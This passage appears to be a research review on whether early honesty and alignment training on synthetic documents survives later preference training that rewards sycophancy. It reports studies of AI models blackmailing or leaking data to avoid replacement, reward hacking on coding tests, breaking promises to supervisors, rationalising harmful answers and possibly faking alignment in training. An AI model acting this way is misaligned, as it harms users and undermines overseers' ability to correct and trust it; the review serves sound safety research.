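Suppose early training cuts the rate at which a model endorses false beliefs from 30% to 2%. A push of 1 then raises the rate to about 5%, compared with 54% for a model that starts at 30%. A push of 4 raises it to about 53%, compared with 96%. Early training therefore makes the model more resistant to a bad reward, but a strong push can still make it endorse false beliefs about half the time.

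The cut from 30% to 2% lowers the log-odds by about 3, so a later reward that raises them by 3 would return the model to roughly 30%. How much early training helps therefore depends on how much the later reward raises the log-odds.

The drift penalty, which helps preserve whatever honesty the model starts with, shows the same result. Moving from 2% to 53% produces a KL divergence of about 1.4 on these prompts, compared with only about 0.11 for moving from 30% to 53%. The reward therefore has to outweigh a penalty roughly twelve times as large to corrupt the better model to the same degree. The log-odds rule already includes this penalty, so the comparison isn't an additional argument for acting early.

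However, the penalty measures drift from the model that enters the preference stage, which has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, fine-tuning alone raised the share of correct answers that Gemma 2 2B dropped under pressure from 2% to 63%, though the base model's score may be unreliable. The effects of early training have to survive fine-tuning before they can protect a model from the influence of the ratings.

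### What examples leave out

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with post-training that early training is supposed to solve. Post-training teaches by example, and no set of examples covers every situation a model will meet. Even in familiar situations, the behavior in the examples may fit more than one motive.

Training examples in which an assistant confirms a user's correct answer could teach it either to confirm correct answers or to agree with users. Many of Africa and Mani's models learned to agree with users from examples meant to fit both lessons. A document can supply the reason that such examples leave out, for instance by describing an assistant that checks a claim before agreeing because the user is relying on its judgment.

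A model may fall back on expectations it learned in pretraining when it meets situations that its post-training examples don't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think this explains why some of Anthropic's Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. Most of the training meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless consisted of ordinary chat, without tasks in which the model used tools. When given a dramatic scenario about an AI at work, the models apparently continued it as a story. In one of these tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the character it had learned in post-training.

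Some evidence also suggests that sycophancy starts to develop during pretraining. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* tracks activation directions linked to different personas, including a sycophantic one, through the pretraining of two open models, Olmo 3 and Apertus. Directions that formed early could still steer the models after post-training. Post-training evidently builds on such traits instead of replacing them, so it makes sense to work on them before post-training.

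### How developers make the documents

The developer begins with a description of the intended behaviour, which may be a few bullet points or a long constitution. A language model turns each part into many documents, such as news articles, research papers, forum threads and short stories. The documents have no user and assistant turns, and the model being trained learns to predict their text as it learned to predict web pages. Developers usually mix these documents with ordinary pretraining text, and Baines and colleagues used equal amounts of each.

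Kutasov and colleagues compared this format with chat by rewriting sets of documents about Claude's constitution as conversations, in which a user asked about the assistant's values and the assistant replied with the same information. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than those trained on conversations. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that pretraining gets models used to learning facts from documents, whereas a conversation full of unfamiliar claims might teach the model that the assistant invents things when asked. If so, teaching honesty through chat alone could slightly encourage fabrication.

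Badly made documents can cause other problems. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its good traits and on example conversations that displayed them. In an early attempt, many of the conversations showed the model sensibly asking for clarification. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Similarly, training on hundreds of examples of an AI correcting its users' mistakes could presumably produce a model that also corrects people who are right.

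The team now plans each document around a trait, an action that shows it and the reason for the action. Another model criticises and rewrites the draft, and a final step checks for overused patterns. The method is harder than it sounds. The team had spent many weeks on midtraining without good results, and had often damaged the model's abilities.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the most controlled test of intervening before post-training. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by a 50-billion-token midtraining stage, and varied only the material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, describing AIs that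 behaved badly in one case and well in the other when the stakes were high.

The researchers thought a model might learn how AIs behave from what it reads, then behave the same way when told it is an AI. To test this, they wrote 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extended to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

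All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with data from the Olmo 3 project. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. In the last column, the system prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in training | Base model, matched questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, matched questions |
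|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Documents about aligned AI had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions and remained after post-training. They reduced the odds of a misaligned choice about eightfold in the base model and about fivefold in the post-trained one. Post-training therefore removed some of the advantage but left most of it, since the reduction would have stayed eightfold if post-training had changed the odds by the same factor with and without the documents.

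The model trained on documents about misaligned AI started out the most misaligned, but after post-training it was less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text. A model's starting rate therefore doesn't determine its final one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to plenty of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Timing also mattered. Models given the same kind of document only near the end of training still chose the misaligned option 42–43% of the time after post-training.

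Intervening before post-training doesn't require pretraining a new model. Tice and colleagues also took a finished base model and trained it on one billion more tokens, half of them from documents about aligned AI. Its rate of misaligned choices fell to 0.9%. After post-training, the rate was 9% with the same system prompt, matching the model trained on such documents throughout, and 14% when the prompt said only "You are an AI assistant". The rate rose even though nothing in the post-training was meant to reward misaligned choices. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between their documents, which concern AIs escaping human control, and the safety data in post-training, which mostly concerns harmful requests from users.

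The ordinary model is also a fairly weak comparison. Olmo 2 7B, a more capable open model of about the same size, was not trained on these documents and scored 8% with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, so other kinds of good training can evidently produce a similar score. Training on the documents also lowered the post-trained models' scores on standard tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, and it did not protect against emergent misalignment when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice.

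Some of the questions cover sycophancy and deception, but the headline scores combine every topic, so they don't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from those questions. Choosing between two described actions is also much easier than noticing a user's mistake in conversation and correcting it.

### Teaching the reason for an example

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) focused on the ambiguity of examples. They trained models on synthetic documents discussing a model specification, a developer's written description of how a model should behave. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of that behaviour.

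In their simplest experiment, they gave two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model identical fine-tuning on conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The documents must therefore have determined what the models learned from the fine-tuning.

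This is the best evidence that early documents can determine how a model interprets an ambiguous example. The same approach might teach a model that an assistant agrees with a correct user because the user is correct. However, no rater penalized the model for the lesson about cheese or for preferring cheap furniture, whereas correcting a user may lower its reward.

Li and colleagues also tested agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model manages a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. The specification for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

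| Average rate of harmful actions | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning did nearly as well alone. With the documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples, depending on the model and the type of example. But with enough examples that included reasoning, fine-tuning alone did as well as the combination on Qwen3, and both brought the rate close to zero. Documents may therefore matter most when good examples are scarce.

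These figures support training on explanations, but not the claim that the explanations have to come before post-training. In an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that the team had used instruction-tuned models in the email tests to find out whether the method would help finished models. Those models were trained on the documents after their original post-training but before the new fine-tuning.

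A commenter in the same discussion suggested that the order might matter because a model that already has a sense of itself could treat the documents as instructions to play along with, while a model without one could learn them as facts about what it is. The researcher replied that the method normally starts from a base model, which hasn't yet been taught what it is. The commenter's idea remains a conjecture, since the cheese experiment used only base models and the email experiment used only instruction-tuned ones.

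Explaining the rules also helped more than listing them. Some models trained on bare rules reinterpreted them to justify a harmful action, and Qwen2.5 did so in 20% of cases. Adding reasons to the rules cut this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it only to 12%. A bare rule against lying might similarly let a model decide that a comforting falsehood doesn't count as a lie.

### Stories and documents about Claude

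Anthropic has used these methods on its commercial models since Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves admirably, then fine-tuned them on conversations. Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations with users. They narrated the AI's reasons as well as its actions, including how it set boundaries and handled criticism. Although the stories weren't about blackmail, the rate of blackmail in the test scenario fell from 65% to 19% with a large set of documents and stories.

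To test whether the improvement would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning, and the other three were trained on the constitutional documents before different kinds of fine-tuning. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The models trained on the documents kept their advantage, and reinforcement learning improved them further.

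That is encouraging, but the reward pushed in the same direction as the documents, so this was a much easier test than training with a reward that favours agreement with mistaken users. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its grading if the training rewarded it for doing so, and they say developers also need rewards that are consistent with the constitution.

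Their fine-tuning experiments help explain why reasons matter. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do something unethical, in scenarios much like the test, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the model's values, the rate fell to about 3%. Using the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF to choose the examples did even worse than the simple filter. The researchers think the preference model was unreliable at rating behaviour in these situations, which is a practical reason not to rely only on a reward learned from chat to shape a model's character.

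Supervised fine-tuning produced the same improvement with far less data, using conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Developers can therefore teach principles during post-training as well as before it. Documents and good examples seem to work best together, but the experiments don't isolate how much of the benefit depends on their order.

After training on the documents, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn a description of an honest character without fully applying it to itself.

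### From blackmail to flattery

The shifts in these studies are large on the log-odds scale. Tice and colleagues' documents moved the base model by about 2.1, and so did the documents and stories in the blackmail test. If early training could reduce sycophancy by as much, an opposite shift of about 2 would undo it. With the weak drift penalty that Lamparth and colleagues used, a reward bonus of just 0.04 points would in theory produce that shift.

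Sycophancy might not fall by as much, since most of these tests concern blackmail, sabotage or multiple-choice dilemmas. Blackmail is dramatic and nearly everyone recognises it as wrong, and a story about a principled AI gives a model an obvious alternative. Flattery happens in ordinary conversations and often looks like kindness, and avoiding it requires the model to notice that the user is mistaken, so a model that refuses to blackmail an engineer could still praise the engineer's bad design.

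There is even less evidence about calibration. A document can describe an AI that admits uncertainty, but it can't identify which of the model's own answers are wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are often already well calibrated when they answer directly, so the main difficulty is preserving that calibration through post-training.

Google DeepMind came closer to testing flattery. In one of its four tests, Gemini played a therapist, and another model played a client who tried over many turns to get Gemini to confirm the client's delusions. In another, an auditing model spent five turns trying to make Gemini violate one of its intended traits, for instance by changing its mind whenever the user expressed a new opinion. Fine-tuning on example conversations improved results on all four tests, and midtraining on documents improved them on most. The first midtrained models could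 list their intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation, so a model's claim to be honest is poor evidence that it is.

The team also investigated why one version had become worse at resisting delusions. They suspected its example conversations, more than 20% of which contained emotional validation. Removing those examples reduced the share of responses that opened with validation from 26% to 20%, but the model confirmed delusions about as much as before. Sympathy could apparently be reduced here without reducing agreement with false beliefs, although Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth increased both.

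Researchers disagree about how long such gains last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects tended to disappear after training in reasoning, and Baines and colleagues overrode them with a small amount of conflicting data.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught an already post-trained OpenAI model a constitution that included a rule to be honest, and measured its lying directly with the MASK test. The model lied less after being trained on the documents and fine-tuned, but its rate of lying returned almost to the original level after reinforcement learning, even though the judge rewarded it for following the constitution.

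## Whether early training survives a reward that pulls the other way

Early honesty training is most useful if it survives later preference training that rewards agreeing with mistaken users. Most studies have tested it under easier conditions, where the later training either rewarded the same good behaviour or had little to do with it. Several 2026 studies used harder tests, and the early training often held up poorly.

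### Fading without opposition

Researchers at OpenAI tested the documents that Tice and colleagues had generated about aligned and misaligned AIs on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, roughly 340 million tokens, and another on the same number about misaligned AIs. A third copy got neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. They received no safety training, because it might have hidden the documents' effect.

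On the multiple-choice questions that matched the documents, the models ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together than in the original study. The order mostly disappeared in conversation, where the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five of seven tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations. For that test, the researchers picked conversations that tended to draw deceptive replies, had each model write the next turn, and used another model to look for deception in the tested model's reasoning. Training on aligned documents helped on a blackmail test, but the copy trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. On tasks where the models acted as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

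Nobody designed this post-training to oppose the documents, so an early lesson can fail to show up in behaviour even without a contrary reward. The reinforcement learning may not have erased the lesson, since the documents may never have influenced ordinary conversation. Both sets of documents left the models at least as well behaved in chat as the copy trained without them, so perhaps reading about alignment mattered more than how the AIs in the stories behaved. OpenAI suggests that using other kinds of documents, using more of them or starting earlier might work better.

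### How little it takes to override a lesson

Baines and colleagues built a setting where they controlled both the early training and whatever opposed it. In an invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, whose rules cover skill and taking turns but not cost, or choose the cheapest crew.

Researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter for choosing crews. After some general fine-tuning, they gave it 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the crew required by the charter was later not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing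 a cheaper crew, and the model followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, the two versions of the model discussed and endorsed the charter about equally.

The early lesson was less fragile than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives and every example that distinguished between them favoured profit. Still, preference data may have a similar structure. When the user is right, the honest answer and the agreeable one are usually the same, so a small number of comparisons involving mistaken users could decide which habit the model learns. If raters prefer correction in those cases, those comparisons could instead protect honesty.

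Adding more early documents didn't solve the problem. Across three models and a wide range of doses, the fine-tuning examples influenced the choice of crew more than the amount of midtraining did. After the conflicting examples, the model also followed the charter much less often as the charter's choice became more expensive. A model's honesty might weaken similarly, so that it corrects users when it would lose little approval by doing so but agrees with them when a correction would be unwelcome.

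Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' effect even without contrary examples. In a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning on voyages where both motives led to the same choice. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of voyage, without written reasoning, they raised it by 8 points. Models that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheaper crew. Perhaps "take the lowest price" is an easier rule to find by trial and error than a charter with several clauses. Agreeing with the user is also an easier rule than checking what the user said. But Baines and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once, so small differences could be noise.

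### A reward that opposes one rule

Khursheed and colleagues came closest to testing honesty under a contrary reward. They taught their constitution to gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, then rewarded the model for breaking the rule against helping with serious harm, but only when the harmful request was disguised as a mathematics problem.

In the original model, harmful answers to disguised requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models that had learned the constitution reached 60% by then and caught up with the original by step 120. The delay didn't come from the relevant rule, since a model taught a constitution without that rule learned the harmful behaviour about as slowly.

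Honesty held up better. The same reward raised the original model's rate of lying on the MASK test, but hardly changed it in the models that had learned the constitution, which included a rule to be honest. This is the most encouraging evidence that early honesty training can survive an opposing reward, although that reward opposed a different rule and was never given for lying. However, rewarding cheating on coding tasks increased lying in one of the two constitution-trained models tested, as did ordinary training on bug fixes.

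The models that broke the rule against harm still remembered it. In 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned in writing that their rules didn't cover the request, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers after the same training. An honesty rule could lose its effect in the same way if a model came to classify agreement with a nervous user as tact.

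### Stated beliefs and learned behaviour

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tests whether training a model on documents can control what it learns from later training. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests often become misaligned in unrelated ways. Describing the cheating as acceptable in the training prompt can prevent this broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny tried to provide the same protection in advance by training models on about 200 million tokens of documents that present cheating as a way for developers to find flaws in their tests.

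The documents changed what Llama 3.3 70B said. It defended the idea under hostile questioning and judged its own cheating more favourably. But once reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, its misalignment scores in four runs were 0.37 to 0.55, worse than the 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. In a control experiment, other documents described cheating AIs as judging actions by their consequences. A model trained on those documents reasoned that way more often after it learned to cheat.

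Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents at this scale can create a new association but does not easily override an existing one. They tested one model in one training environment, so this is still a hypothesis. It matters for sycophancy because models seem to associate warmth with agreement, as the experiments on warm system prompts suggested. Documents about a kind assistant that corrects people might teach a model to describe kindness and honesty as compatible without breaking that association.

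A model can also represent what its developers want and still do whatever it expects a grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in checkpoints from OpenAI's o3 reinforcement learning that had received no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on documents that made opposite claims. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool it needed for a coding task.

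The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. An early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. The effect of the belief about the grader grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. A test that tempted the models to falsify reports showed the same pattern. In separate tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more and more on coding style but changed little on conflicts between users, leadership and the law, so they weren't simply absorbing documents better.

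If preference training has a similar effect, documents saying that developers value honesty could lose their influence over a model once it learns that raters favour agreement. A test that obviously rewards honesty would miss the problem, because the model would be honest there to get the reward. However, o3's rewards came from training focused on capabilities, and nobody has yet shown that training on human approval makes honesty depend so heavily on the grader.

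### Drift back towards pretraining

One older hypothesis gives some reason to expect early training to last. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to pull them back towards what they learned in pretraining. They present this as a problem because it makes safety training easy to undo, but if honesty were part of pretraining, the same pull would help to restore it.

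Their theory treats training as compressing several datasets into one model. A small amount of new data then disturbs the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

size of dataset × change in the model's KL divergence from it ≈ the same for every dataset

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, new data disturbs the alignment about 1,000 times as much.

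Ji and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training lost their safety faster at first and then levelled off. They started out safer, which partly explains the faster loss, but they also tended to end up less safe than the others. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

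The theory gives less reason to expect early honesty training to last than it seems to. A few hundred million tokens of documents are a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens of web text, so the formula implies that their effect would be about as fragile as that of fine-tuning data. A model that drifts back towards pretraining also drifts towards whatever it learned from web text, including the tendency Yao and colleagues found in base models to side with an answer that someone in the prompt endorses. Tice and colleagues got similar results after post-training from documents added late and from about ten times as many spread throughout, although a law based on dataset size would predict better results from the larger set.

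The charter experiment fits elasticity only partly. Profit-seeking is common in ordinary text, so 164 examples may have let the model fall back on a motive it already had. But Baines and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training a model on documents about profit and making 2% of the later examples favour the charter. Its profit-seeking choices fell from 92% to 46%, and it could not have been falling back on the charter, because the researchers had invented it. The change was smaller than in the other direction (about 2.6 in log-odds, compared with 4.1), and elasticity does predict that asymmetry. Ji and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning on small datasets, so their results are weak evidence about a long run of reinforcement learning with a contrary reward.

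### What the results have in common

The table sorts the results by whether the later training rewarded the early lesson (aligned), had no clear bearing on it (neutral) or opposed it (contrary). It leaves out work by Højmark and colleagues, who used documents to probe models after reinforcement learning.

| Study | Early training | Later pressure | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents about Claude's constitution | Aligned: reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Alignment tests | Advantage lasted |
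| Khursheed and colleagues | Documents and fine-tuning on a constitution | Aligned: a judge rewarded following it | Lying on MASK | Almost back to the original rate |
| Tice and colleagues | Documents about aligned AIs | Mostly neutral: fine-tuning and DPO | Misaligned multiple-choice answers | 9%, or 34% without the documents |
| OpenAI | The same kind of documents | Neutral: fine-tuning and RLVR | Multiple-choice, chat and agent tests | Clear advantage only on multiple choice |
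| Baines and colleagues | Documents about the charter | Neutral: examples fitting both motives | Following the charter | 90% |
| Baines and colleagues | The same | Neutral: reinforcement learning without written reasoning | Following the charter | 8 points above the control |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Full constitution training | Neutral towards honesty: reward for harmful answers | Lying on MASK | Barely rose |
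| Khursheed and colleagues | The same | Contrary: reward for harmful answers | Harmful answers to disguised requests | Same as the original model by step 120 |
| Baines and colleagues | Documents about the charter | Contrary: 2% of examples favoured profit | Following the charter | 13% |
| Jose and Stastny | Documents excusing cheating | Contrary, indirectly: reward for cheating, which tends to spread misalignment | Broader misalignment | Worse than without the documents |

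Khursheed and colleagues suggest that early lessons lasted in previous studies because the later reward didn't favour the opposite behaviour. The table partly supports this. A reward that directly opposed the lesson overrode it in both cases where researchers used one, and behaviour that the reward didn't target mostly lasted. But lessons also faded under neutral training, and the honesty gains on MASK faded under a reward meant to reinforce them. At these scales, an early lesson seems to last only if the later reward doesn't oppose it, and it may fade even then. This pattern is tentative because the studies differ in many other ways, including model size and how closely the test resembled the documents.

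The contrary pressures were also strong. The reward for harmful answers moved the original gpt-oss-20b by about 4 in log-odds, and the 164 examples moved GLM-4.5-Air by about as much, which matches the stronger of the two pushes in the earlier worked examples. Ordinary preference data favours agreement with mistaken users weakly and inconsistently, so honesty learned in early training might survive it better than the charter survived fine-tuning.

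A model that starts out honest doesn't necessarily stay honest. When Bottman and Oblomkov tested their "generous, then cut" schedule, the original model and the one trained generously first started out almost equally honest (94.2% and 96.5%), but only the second stayed mostly honest. It had already practised the proofs that earn a reward for an honest answer. It had also settled on the right answer to the other problems in the training data, which removed some of the pressure to bluff.

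Claude 2's reward model scored explained corrections much higher than bare ones, so a model that already explains mistakes clearly would probably lose less reward by being honest, and might gain some. This suggests that early training should teach a model how to correct people well, in addition to describing an assistant that does so.

### The cost of success

Early training strong enough to withstand a bad reward might also prevent a good reward from correcting the model. Suppose a developer's training documents portray an honest assistant as one that never changes its answer, or that expresses doubt about every claim. Raters would be right to mark such answers down, and the developer would want the model to learn from those ratings.

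At the moment, most early lessons are probably too weak to make correcting them later seriously difficult. A developer who had taught the charter by mistake could have fixed most of the damage with 164 examples. But bad lessons sometimes last, as Tice and colleagues found with documents about misaligned AIs added near the end of training.

It can also be hard to tell whether a correction has worked. GLM-4.5-Air still endorsed the charter after it had mostly stopped following it. A contrary reward might just teach the model to argue around the old rule, and more documents may not help either. Jose and Stastny's results suggest that more documents could change how the model describes honesty without removing the old association. However, the association that Jose and Stastny failed to override came from pretraining and was probably much stronger than anything a developer would add.

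Tice and colleagues raise the more speculative danger that a model might recognise it is in training and fake the desired behaviour to protect its existing preferences. They see this as a reason to instil good preferences before post-training, so that a model is less likely to acquire bad ones and then protect them. If they are right, a mistake at that stage would be especially hard to correct, because the model might protect the resulting preferences too.

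Africa and Mani found that, by their measure, sycophantic models' answers varied only about a tenth as much as those of models that exploit grading flaws. A mistaken but coherent idea of honesty could be just as stable, so developers should check for one before post-training by testing the model with users who are right and with evidence that should change its answer.

### The missing experiment

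No published study appears to have trained a model on documents about honesty and then given it preference training known to reward agreement with mistaken users. A partial test would take little work. Tice and colleagues followed the Olmo 3 recipe for DPO, and Blank and colleagues found that this stage made Olmo 3 much more likely to drop correct answers under pushback. Tice's team has released its models, so anyone could run the same pushback test on the versions trained with and without documents about aligned AIs. Those documents mostly concern high-stakes dilemmas, so a poor result wouldn't show that documents about honesty would also fail.

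A proper experiment would start from one base model and make two versions. One would train on documents about an assistant that corrects mistaken users, accepts good evidence and explains why it does both. The other would train on the same amount of unrelated text. Both would then go through identical supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference training with a reward that favours agreeing with false beliefs, correcting them, or neither. Blank and colleagues have shown how to reverse the reward without changing the texts, by swapping the labels on their pairs of answers.

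For each version, the researchers would need to measure the reward gap from Shapira and colleagues' analysis using that version's own answers. Early training could change the gap, for example by improving the model's explanations, so the same reward model might push the two versions by different amounts.

Researchers should also compare the results in log-odds. Suppose the ordinary version endorses false beliefs 30% of the time before preference training and the honest version 5%, a difference of 2.1 in log-odds. If the reward raises both by 2, they end up at 76% and 28%, and the honest version keeps its full advantage even though it endorses false beliefs much more often than before. If the honest version instead reaches 60%, it keeps only about a third of the advantage. Repeating the test at several levels of optimisation pressure would show whether the advantage shrinks gradually or drops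 suddenly.

Researchers should test sycophancy after every stage of training, as Yang and colleagues did. The tests should use open conversation as well as multiple-choice questions, and include users who are right, so that a model that never changes its answer isn't counted as honest. Each combination also needs several runs, which most existing studies lack.

The same experiment could also measure how much harder it is to correct a mistake in early training when that training lasts. A third version of the model would learn a mistaken idea of honesty, such as never changing an answer once given, and then receive a reward for responding properly to evidence. Developers could then count how many more examples it took to correct than the ordinary version.
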